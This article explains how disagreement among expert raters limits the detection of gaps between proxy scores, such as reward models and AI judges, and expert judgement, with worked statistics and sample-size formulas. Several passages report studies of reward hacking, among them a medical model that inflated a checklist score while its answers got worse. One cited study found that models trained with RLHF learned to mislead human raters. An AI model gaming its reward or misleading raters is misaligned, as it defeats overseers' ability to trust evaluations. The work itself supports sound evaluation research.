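# How Rater Disagreement Limits the Measurement of Gaps Between Proxy Scores and Expert Judgement

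## Proxy scores, gold labels and rater disagreement

AI developers train and test their systems on far more outputs than experts could read, so they judge most outputs with a cheap automatic score. For computer code, the score may come from a suite of tests. For open-ended answers, it often comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human choices to predict which answers people prefer, or from a second language model that checks each answer against a list of criteria. Such a score is a proxy for the gold label, a careful expert judgement that is too expensive to collect for every output.

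Suppose a company is building a chatbot that answers medical questions. A reward model gives every answer a proxy score from 0 to 100, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. An answer's gold label is the average rating that all qualified physicians would give it on the same scale. Nobody can ask all of them, so the company runs a spot check in which two physicians rate each of 200 sampled answers. Each item in the spot check consists of an answer, the patient's question and the question that the physicians have to settle. If the proxy scores for the 200 answers average 78 and the physicians' ratings average 71, the company estimates the proxy–gold gap (the average proxy score minus the average gold label) at 7 points.

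The figure of 71 is only an estimate, because physicians disagree. One gives an answer 85 because the dose is right, and another gives the same answer 60 because the warning comes too late. Other physicians, or another 200 answers, might have produced an average of 68 or 75. The 7-point gap could therefore reflect a fault in the reward model or just chance, and how likely each is depends on how much the raters differ and how many ratings the company bought.

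### Goodhart's law

Developers look for a gap because of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training favours whatever raises the score, which includes real quality but also anything scored highly by mistake. As training goes on, the score can keep rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

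*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a model to answer medical questions. An AI judge checked each answer against a checklist, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria met. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on this reward raised the checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. An AI judge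 applied both sets of criteria, so it is unknown how practising physicians would have judged the answers themselves.

Proxy scores and expert judgement can also improve together. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), a model trained in simulated clinical encounters improved on its automatic scores, and clinicians in a blind comparison preferred its work to the original model's in 87.6% of 97 cases. Some gaps are also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. Because every score is off by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, and picking the highest-scoring answers cannot make quality worse. If the reward model in the example had scored every answer 7 points too high from the start, the company could train against it safely. The warning sign is a gap that grows during training, and the company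 needs a spot check before training as well as after to detect it.

### The argument from continual correction

Developers can keep updating a proxy by collecting human judgements on the model's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on them. If they do this often enough, the argument goes, the proxy does not drift far. There is good reason to expect this to help, because reward models fail most on unfamiliar material and retraining makes the new outputs familiar. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a proxy's choices between pairs of answers with those of a stronger model. The proxy agreed with the stronger model 75.9% of the time when the answers resembled the proxy's training data and 58.1% of the time when they did not, compared with 50% expected by chance.

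Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the argument over four rounds of retraining. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after about three, and a little overoptimization remained under every design they tried. Models that continued training from an overoptimized predecessor recovered poorly, so early detection matters. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a social chat model at Meta. The company kept updating the reward models with new conversations. It released eight versions to the public and tested each for a week, and seven of them raised user engagement over the baseline.

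Both teams could measure how their models were doing. Wolf and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold label, which could score any number of outputs with no second rater to disagree with it. Meta could compare large groups of real users. A company with 200 physician-rated answers has neither advantage. It can still retrain on a fixed schedule without measuring anything and get some of the benefit, but it won't know how hard to train before the next correction or whether the last one worked. If each round leaves 3 points of drift, and spot checks can't distinguish 3 points from zero, the drift reaches 15 points after five rounds. A comparison with the first model would then reveal it, but users would already have received answers from all five rounds.

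### A gold label without human noise

The best-known experiment on how proxy scores diverge from gold labels used no human raters. Gao and colleagues explained that estimating human preference accurately takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve takes many measurements. They replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which compared pairs of answers and always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At every stage they also scored the outputs with the large model and measured the gap between its scores and the proxy's.

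The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The gain in gold score then followed

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling
- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects the early benefit of optimization and β the rate at which overoptimization eats into it. Under the best-of-*n* formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula also gives a rough value for continual correction. Splitting the same journey into *k* rounds, each with a fresh proxy, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up.

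Curves drawn from human ratings are noisier than these. A reward model gives an answer the same score every time, and using a single model removes disagreement between raters. It can also score another 10,000 answers for only the cost of computing. When Gao and colleagues tried drawing the preference labels at random instead of always following the higher score, their results became noisier, so they kept the deterministic version. They also noted that their experiment could not capture the ways labels themselves can miss what people really want.

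Most later studies have still used a model as the gold label, as Dai and colleagues note, and the practice continues in medicine. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak AI judge and had three stronger models regrade its answers. The training judge's score rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, the two scores stayed close together. Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a better reference but "not ground truth". Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so there could still be a modest gap between the panel and physicians, which nobody has measured.

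Curves from human raters are rarer, but they show the same general rise and fall. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which predates the synthetic experiment, people compared human-written summaries with summaries from models optimized to different degrees. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Even the researchers on that project agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the same rise and fall when crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the final ratings. Rating one model on 805 instructions cost $242 and gave a win rate with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a dip of two or three points between neighbouring models could easily be chance.

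More recently, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories to trace the first part of the curve. They gave more weight to items with higher proxy scores and measured how the average human rating changed, which for most of the work did not require training a new model. Under this mild optimization, human-rated quality rose on average in every dataset. Studies with human raters have thus confirmed the early gain and, in summarization and instruction following, the later decline. However, the exact location of the peak is much harder to determine from human ratings than from a model's.

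### Random error and bias

Random error and bias make a physician's rating of an answer differ from the gold label. Random error can arise when a rater is tired, skims a paragraph or hesitates between two marks, and it has no consistent direction. Bias consistently shifts ratings in one direction, as when a panel happens to consist of strict physicians.

Collecting more ratings reduces only random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of independent ratings. If single ratings scatter around the gold label by 20 points, the average of 100 ratings scatters by 2 points and the average of 400 by 1. If the panel is also 5 points too strict, the average will still be about 5 points too low however many ratings are collected. Some of what looks like random error may not be error, since careful physicians sometimes apply different standards.

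A steady bias distorts a single gap but not the change in the gap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) relies on this. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family graded the same answers, and the researchers checked whether the two score curves diverged. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its whole curve up or down, so it can neither create nor hide a divergence. In the medical example, physicians who are 5 points too strict both before and after training inflate both gaps by 5 points, so the change in the gap is still correct.

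This defence fails when training changes the bias. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that time-limited raters approved a model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the answers were barely more correct. The raters tended to make this error together, so averaging their ratings would have preserved it.

### Noise in training labels and noise in checking labels

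Human disagreement enters the process twice, with different effects, first through the labels that train the proxy. Dubois and colleagues studied this in 2023 with language models that imitated human annotators. When a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt supplied the training labels, no overoptimization appeared, and a developer would have concluded that training could safely go on much longer. When they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the preferences at random, quality rose and then fell as training continued, as it does with human data. They attributed this to inconsistent labels producing a worse reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also made 25% of the labels wrong when they adapted the synthetic experiment of Gao and colleagues, citing agreement rates of 60 to 75% among human annotators.

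Random error in these labels can create a real gap between proxy and gold scores. Suppose that a proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and that both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects for positive noise as well as for quality. Gao and colleagues show that the fraction of the proxy gain that is real equals the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real.

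Rater disagreement also affects the labels used to check the proxy, where it makes an existing gap harder to detect but does not create one. Neither of the two 2023 experiments tested this, because both left the added noise out of the final scoring. Dubois and colleagues justified leaving it out by saying that uniform noise does not change how models rank, which is true with unlimited votes. But flipping a quarter of the votes lowers a true win rate of 60% to 55% and leaves 50% unchanged. This halves a 10-point lead, and detecting a lead half the size takes about four times as many votes.

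Choi and colleagues used real ratings to measure the effect of rating noise on estimates of how sharply the curve of human-rated quality bends. This bend can give early warning that further optimization is yielding smaller gains. On a set of summaries, a second expert rating per item cut the estimate's average error by nearly a third, from 0.0618 to 0.0428. They then added artificial noise to the ratings. Including the bend no longer improved their forecasts once this noise was as large as the ordinary spread of the experts' ratings, or half the spread of the crowdworkers'.

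## Measuring how much raters disagree

How much experts disagree depends on the task, the experts and the outputs, so a company should measure this on its own material before paying for a spot check. A small pilot study is enough. Published agreement figures are a poor substitute because researchers calculate agreement in several incompatible ways and seldom separate the kinds of disagreement that affect a gap differently.

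### Designing a pilot

In the medical example, suppose five physicians each rate the same 40 answers on the 0–100 scale. Several weeks later, each physician rates 10 of those answers again, in a new order. The company records which physician gave each rating, using codes if it wants to keep their names private. The pilot produces 250 ratings.

When several physicians rate the same answers, the company can separate disagreement between physicians from real differences in quality. With only one rating per answer, it could not tell whether a score of 60 reflected a poor answer or a strict physician. Knowing who gave each rating lets the company estimate how lenient each physician is by comparing their averages. The comparison is fair because no physician received better answers than the others.

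The repeat ratings show how far physicians disagree with themselves. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on the size of AI benchmarks, language-model judges scored every combination of system and item three times. A single score would not have been enough to separate a judge's particular reaction to an item from random noise. Human raters also need time to forget their first rating. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot responses were, and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. The study also included catch items, which were pairs of identical responses, to detect inattentive raters. A medical pilot could include an answer with a tenfold overdose for the same purpose.

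The physicians should follow written instructions and work independently. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that if raters may have discussed the cases, their agreement is weak evidence that they understand the instructions the same way. The 40 answers should be a random sample of answers from the model the company intends to check.

### Agreement statistics

The simplest statistic is pairwise agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same item the same label. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs. It does not correct for agreement by chance, which is very common when one label is rare. In an example from Artstein, annotators mark the words that report the renaming of a gene, and these words make up about 1% of the text. Two annotators could mark entirely different words and still agree that 98% of the text contains no renaming.

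Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with what chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar statistic for three or more raters.

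Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two physicians each pass or fail 100 answers from a good model, and then 100 answers from a model that fails about half the time.

| | Good model | Mediocre model |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians pass the answer | 90 | 46 |
| Only physician A passes it | 4 | 4 |
| Only physician B passes it | 4 | 4 |
| Both physicians fail it | 2 | 46 |
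| Pairwise agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Each physician passes 94 of the good model's answers, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%. Perfect agreement would be only 11.3 percentage points higher, and eight disagreements remove 8 of those points.

The low kappa matters if the company wants to identify bad answers, since both physicians failed only 2 of the 10 answers from the good model that at least one of them failed. But for estimating the average pass rate, the physicians are equally noisy on both models. With pass/fail labels, the variance of ratings around an item's average is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree, so the variance is 0.04 in both columns.

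This happens in practice too. For *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating AI systems that retrieve documents, two annotators differed on only 1 of 30 statements, yet kappa was 0 because one annotator had marked every statement as supported, which makes observed and chance agreement equal. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), two pairs of raters grading the relevance of engineering documents had almost the same raw agreement, 76.7% and 77.2%, but kappas of 0.51 and 0.36.

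Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can use alpha with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and can give some disagreements more weight than others. For numerical ratings, they usually square the difference, so ratings of 85 and 80 count as a disagreement of 25, while ratings of 85 and 60 count as 625. For unordered categories, alpha is close to Fleiss' kappa.

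The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the variance in numerical ratings that comes from real differences between items. In its most common form for a single rating,

ICC = *G* / (*G* + *L* + *W*)

where *G* is the variance of the gold labels, *L* is the leniency variance (how much raters differ in average generosity) and *W* is the within-item variance (how much ratings of the same item vary once leniency is removed). James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, lists six variants. Some leave out leniency and some describe the average of several raters instead of one rating, so an ICC means little unless its source states the variant.

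The ICC also falls when the items resemble one another. Suppose that *L* is 25, *W* is 400, and the gold labels have a standard deviation of 20 points. The ICC is then 0.48. If the model's outputs become more uniform and the standard deviation drops to 5 points, the ICC drops to 0.06, even though the physicians are as precise as before. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports this effect with two AI raters. They often gave messages identical scores for qualities such as respect for groups, but the ICC was low because most messages received the same score.

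### Agreement and the smallest detectable gap

None of these statistics alone gives the smallest gap a spot check can detect. They describe individual ratings, while a spot check estimates an average, whose precision depends on the number of items and raters. They also don't account for the proxy, whose errors may be much larger on some items than on others.

The agreement rate between the proxy and the raters doesn't determine the gap between their scores, because it doesn't reflect the direction of the errors. If a proxy and an expert disagree on 8 of 100 pass/fail labels, the gap could be 8 percentage points if the proxy is too generous every time, or zero if there are four errors in each direction. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of long professional tasks, compared an AI grader with the majority verdict of three experts. The grader wrongly passed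 2.4% of the criteria and wrongly failed 1.4%, so it made errors on 3.8% of them but overstated the pass rate by only 1 percentage point.

Comparing disagreement directly with the gap can also mislead. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated analyses that AI agents had written with and without added skills. Their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point advantage of the agents with skills, and the ICC was −0.15. The researchers treated their results as exploratory, which was sensible for a small sample. But the 0.67 points are the typical disagreement about one analysis, so a large enough sample could still detect a 0.39-point difference between averages even if experts disagreed just as much about each analysis.

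### Splitting the variance

To plan a spot check, the company needs variances in the units of its own scale. It can treat each rating as a sum:

rating = gold label + leniency + stable reaction + inconsistency

A physician who scores every answer 5 points higher than colleagues do is lenient. One who always marks down an answer that omits drug interactions has a stable reaction to that answer. One who gives the same answer 70 today and 80 next month is inconsistent. Within-item variance combines stable reactions and inconsistency. The company also needs the item variance, which is how much the difference between the proxy score and the gold label varies from item to item.

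The pilot provides all of these. The values below are invented.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within-item variance | For each pair of physicians, take the difference between their ratings of every answer and halve the variance of those differences; average over pairs | 800 / 2 = 400 |
| Inconsistency | Half the average squared difference between a physician's two ratings of the same answer | 320 / 2 = 160 |
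| Stable reactions | Within-item variance minus inconsistency | 400 − 160 = 240 |
| Leniency variance | Variance of the physicians' averages, minus within-item variance divided by the number of answers | 35 − 400/40 = 25 |
| Item variance | Variance across answers of the proxy score minus the physicians' average, minus within-item variance divided by the number of physicians | 305 − 400/5 = 225 |

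The subtractions in the last two rows remove noise that would otherwise inflate the result. Even five equally lenient physicians would have slightly different averages over 40 answers, because their reactions and inconsistencies do not cancel exactly. The average of five ratings only estimates the gold label, so even a perfect proxy would seem to have errors of varying size.

The pilot estimates the within-item standard deviation much more precisely than the leniency standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, the within-item standard deviation of 20 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 22. The leniency standard deviation is 5 points, but its interval runs from about 2 to 17, because five physicians provide only five averages. Adding answers would barely narrow that interval. A company that expects to rely on a few raters should therefore recruit more physicians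 for the pilot, even if each rates fewer answers.

Separating stable reactions from inconsistency shows whether a second rating from the same physician is worth collecting. That rating averages out only the inconsistency, leaving a variance of 240 + 160/2 = 320 in this example. A rating from a second physician also averages out the stable reactions, leaving (240 + 160)/2 = 200. Stable reactions seem to have been important in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original on the five-point scale, but alpha between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

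### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of chatbots' medical answers, includes physicians' judgements of whether an answer meets a particular criterion, such as one about referring emergencies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of answers and criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

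Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 or 0 and divided the variance into three parts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, the rubric criterion for 15.8%, and the residual for 81.8%. They call the physician's share an ICC, but a low value here means that physicians differ little in how lenient they are, whereas a low value of the ICC defined earlier means that ratings carry little information about the items.

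Leniency therefore explains little of the disagreement between physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But leniency can still cause most of the error in a spot check that uses very few raters. The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in physicians' pass rates. If one physician judged 200 cases on a single criterion, the residual would add about 2.7 points of error to the average, less than half of what the physician's leniency would add.

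The criterion's 15.8% mostly reflects how hard each criterion is to meet rather than disagreement, since the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

The residual of 81.8% includes real differences between cases as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model had terms for physicians and criteria but none for individual cases. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, that difference goes into the residual. The rate of disagreement gives a rough idea of how much these differences contribute. About 22% of pairs of physicians disagreed, so the variance of verdicts on the same case was about 0.11, or 60% of the total variance of 0.18. At least 20 of the residual's 81.8 percentage points must then come from real differences between cases.

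The data cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement is stable. No physician judged the same case twice, and 94.1% of the cases each had exactly two physician raters, so most disputes are one-to-one ties. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency might account for 20% to 40% of the remaining disagreement, but they extrapolate this from pathology.

They also tried to predict which cases physicians would dispute. Disputes were more common when a case lacked information, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. A model using features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Another model, which used a numerical representation of the whole text, did no better than guessing. At least for medical answers, a company can't yet replace a pilot with automatic text analysis.

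### Repeat readings in pathology

Unlike HealthBench, breast pathology has repeat readings. Forty-nine US pathologists each examined 60 biopsies, then re-examined the same slides at least nine months later. In related work, researchers compared 6,900 diagnoses by 115 pathologists with the consensus of three specialists.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement with other pathologists | Agreement with specialists' consensus |
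|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to a milk duct) | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 87% |

For atypia, pathologists differed from their colleagues in 57% of comparisons and from their own earlier reading in 47%, so most of the disagreement would remain even if a single pathologist read every slide. The annotators who compared chatbot responses showed the opposite pattern. A company cannot know which pattern its own raters follow unless it has them rate some of the same items again.

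Across all diagnoses, the 115 pathologists agreed with the consensus 75.3% of the time. The researchers deliberately included many biopsies with atypia, the hardest category, so agreement in everyday practice is probably higher. The specialists who set the consensus were unanimous on only 75% of the cases before they discussed them.

Pathologists can be much more consistent when the task is narrow. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, they judged whether the level of a protein that helps guide treatment was above a cut-off in 15 tumour samples. When they judged the samples again on a second day, they gave the same verdict 95.9% of the time for a 1% cut-off and 91.4% for a 50% cut-off. They had received training, and some may have remembered samples from the first day.

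### Agreement on professional work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on legal, financial, engineering and other tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that agreement was 71% between experts and 66% between experts and an automated grader. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, where a win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The agreement between experts, 70.8% before rounding, could therefore mean that anywhere from 42% to 71% of the paired verdicts were identical, depending on how many disagreements involved a tie. Experts who chose among the three verdicts at random would score 56%.

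An automated grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If five out of six experts prefer report A, two experts picked at random will agree 72% of the time, but a grader that always chooses A will agree with a random expert 83% of the time. James also warns against using human agreement as a hard ceiling. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. They agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, and the researchers call 71.4% a practical upper bound for a model trained on these labels. Because a grader can exceed the agreement rate between experts, GDPval's automated grader may also be further from the best possible performance than the five-point difference suggests.

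Agreement is far higher when experts only have to check facts. In Singh and colleagues' study, three experts judged AI work on 50 long tasks. Their pairwise agreement averaged 99.8%, with criteria weighted by importance. The criteria specified expected values, tolerances and formatting, which left almost nothing to interpret. This shows that experts can apply the criteria consistently, but they might still disagree about whether the criteria capture good work.

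Experts can disagree even when the criteria are meant to be objective. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) required criteria that most readers would apply in the same way, but two experts grading legal and financial answers reached a kappa of only 0.59 over 101 tasks. Broader verdicts can produce even less agreement. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), reviewers judged whether an agent's summaries of the practical impact of research were usable, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa fell to 0.35 when they also had to separate summaries that needed editing from those they could accept unchanged.

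Raters can also agree because the work is so bad that it is easy to judge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept AI agents' work on freelance projects, and reports agreement above 94%. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time, so the reported figure is weak evidence that evaluators could recognize acceptable work. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the least capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. A pilot that uses outputs from an older, weaker model may therefore underestimate how much experts will disagree about the current one.

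## Calculating the smallest gap a budget can detect

Before paying for a spot check, a company can calculate how large a gap the check is likely to detect. The calculation uses the variances from the pilot and three numbers the company chooses: items (*N*), ratings per item (*K*) and different raters (*R*).

### The variance of an estimated gap

The estimated gap can miss the true gap for several reasons:

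- The proxy overrates some items more than others, and the sample may contain too many of one kind. Averaging over *N* items reduces the item variance *I* to *I*/*N*.
- Physicians react differently to the same answer and are not fully consistent. The check averages *NK* ratings, which reduces the within-item variance *W* to *W*/(*NK*).
- The panel may be stricter or more lenient than physicians in general. A physician brings the same leniency to every rating, so the check contains only *R* independent values of it, and the leniency variance *L* falls to *L*/*R*.

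These errors are independent of one another, so their variances add up:

Var(estimated gap) = *I*/*N* + *W*/(*NK*) + *L*/*R*

Rating more items reduces *I*/*N* and *W*/(*NK*) but leaves *L*/*R* exactly where it was.

In the medical example, the pilot gave an item variance of 225, a within-item variance of 400 and a leniency variance of 25. If the same two physicians rate all 200 answers, the variance of the estimated gap is 225/200 + 400/400 + 25/2, or 14.6, and the standard error is its square root, 3.8 points. The choice of physicians accounts for 85% of that variance. If the company instead divides the same 400 ratings among 20 physicians, who rate 20 answers each, the variance falls to 3.4 and the standard error to 1.8 points.

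The term *L*/*R* applies only when the raters share the work equally. When they don't, the company should replace *R* with 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the ratings. If one of ten physicians supplies half the ratings and the other nine split the rest equally, the panel is equivalent to only 3.6 physicians with equal workloads.

### From the standard error to the smallest detectable gap

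At the 5% significance level, a company concludes that there is a gap if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Half of all estimates would then fall below the threshold, so the check would miss the gap half the time. For the check to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

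smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(*I*/*N* + *W*/(*NK*) + *L*/*R*)

A company that wants a 90% chance of finding the gap should use 3.24 instead of 2.8.

*Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, a guide from MDRC, a US organization that evaluates social programmes, explains that the smallest detectable gap refers to the true gap, a point that is often misunderstood. An estimate only about 70% as large can be significant. In the medical example, the smallest detectable gap with two physicians is 10.7 points and an estimate becomes significant at 7.5, so the company's 7-point estimate is not significant. With 20 physicians, these figures fall to 5.1 and 3.6 points, and the same estimate would be strong evidence of a gap.

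The multiplier of 2.8 also assumes that the company knows the standard error accurately. If leniency is the main source of error and the company must estimate it from the panel, the multiplier is about 3.15 for ten raters, 3.8 for five and more than 5 for three. A larger pilot helps because its estimate of leniency does not depend on the few people in the spot check.

### A calculation from HealthBench

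The physicians' verdicts in HealthBench provide realistic values for these variances. Borgohain and Mariathas report that 77.0% of cases passed, so a yes/no verdict has a total variance of 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. The variance of verdicts on the same case is about half the 22.5% disagreement rate, or 0.1125. Leniency accounts for 0.0043 of that, which leaves a within-item variance of 0.108. The remaining 0.065 of the total variance comes from real differences between cases.

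The dataset has no proxy scores, so suppose the company has scored so many outputs that it already knows its proxy's average. Only the average gold label is then uncertain, and the item variance is 0.065. If ten physicians give 400 cases one rating each, the standard error is √(0.065/400 + 0.108/400 + 0.0043/10), or 2.9 percentage points, and the smallest detectable gap is 8.2 points. Other designs with one rating per case give the following results.

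| Cases | Physicians | Smallest detectable gap | Result without the leniency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 8.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 4,000 | 10 | 6.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 400 | 40 | 6.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 4,000 | 40 | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 10 | 5.8 points | 0 points |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same ten physicians lowers the smallest detectable gap from 8.2 to 6.1 points. Dividing the original 400 ratings among 40 physicians lowers it almost as much. With only ten physicians, the smallest detectable gap cannot fall below about 5.8 points however many cases they rate, and the limit is closer to 6.5 points if the company has to estimate their leniency from the spot check alone.

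Having few cases also limits how small a gap can be detected. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that in psychology experiments where people respond to a set of stimuli, adding more people does not raise the chance of detecting an effect to 100%, because the stimuli are also only a sample. In the HealthBench example, even if every physician in the world rated the same 400 cases, the smallest detectable gap would be 3.6 points.

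A company that already knows which gap matters can turn the formula around. To detect a gap *g*, it needs

*N* = (*I* + *W*/*K*) / ((*g*/2.8)² − *L*/*R*)

items. For a 5-point gap on the HealthBench figures, 40 physicians would need about 820 cases and 20 physicians about 1,700. Fourteen physicians would need 14,700, and with 13 the denominator is negative, so no number of cases would be enough.

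These figures probably understate the problem for a check that uses only one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated leniency across 34 criteria, but a physician who is strict about emergency referrals may be relaxed about tone. When they allowed for this in their model, the variance they had attributed to criteria fell by half, or about 0.014. If that half reflects how differently physicians apply the same criterion, the leniency variance for a single criterion is about 0.019 instead of 0.0043. The smallest gap ten physicians could detect would then be about 12 points.

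Leniency can vary much more on other tasks. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three people rated recordings of voice assistants. One rater's scores for speech clarity averaged 3.74 and another's averaged 4.85. Even if the third rater's average was exactly halfway between them, the standard deviation of leniency would be about 0.56 points. Three raters who differ that much could not reliably detect a gap below 0.9 points, however many recordings they rated. Speech clarity was one of the two qualities on which the raters differed most, so this is close to a worst case for that study.

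### Confidence intervals that ignore the raters

The standard error is usually calculated as the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. This assumes the ratings are independent, but ratings from the same person share that person's leniency. With ten physicians and 400 HealthBench cases, a 95% confidence interval calculated this way would contain the true average only about 84% of the time, and increasing the cases to 4,000 with the same physicians would lower that to about 45%. The estimate would still improve with more cases, but the interval would shrink much faster than the error.

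*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same pattern with AI judges. Messing used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for human raters, to extend the variance formula to include prompt wording. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. When three AI judges graded 141 answers for safety, differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. These percentages do not transfer to human panels, because physicians may differ less than AI models from competing companies do, but the same arithmetic applies.

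The effect also appears with human raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used existing ratings to simulate comparisons between two models. One model's labels came from the same pool as the human ratings, and the other's were the same except that 30% were randomly changed. In one dataset, each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20 social media comments. When the simulation ignored these groups, 500 ratings were enough to tell the models apart on accuracy. When it kept each batch and its raters together, the number rose to 2,500. On several other measures it only doubled, to 1,000. The researchers tried only a few sample sizes, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the fivefold increase is approximate. The analysis also requires a record of who gave each rating, which most datasets lack.

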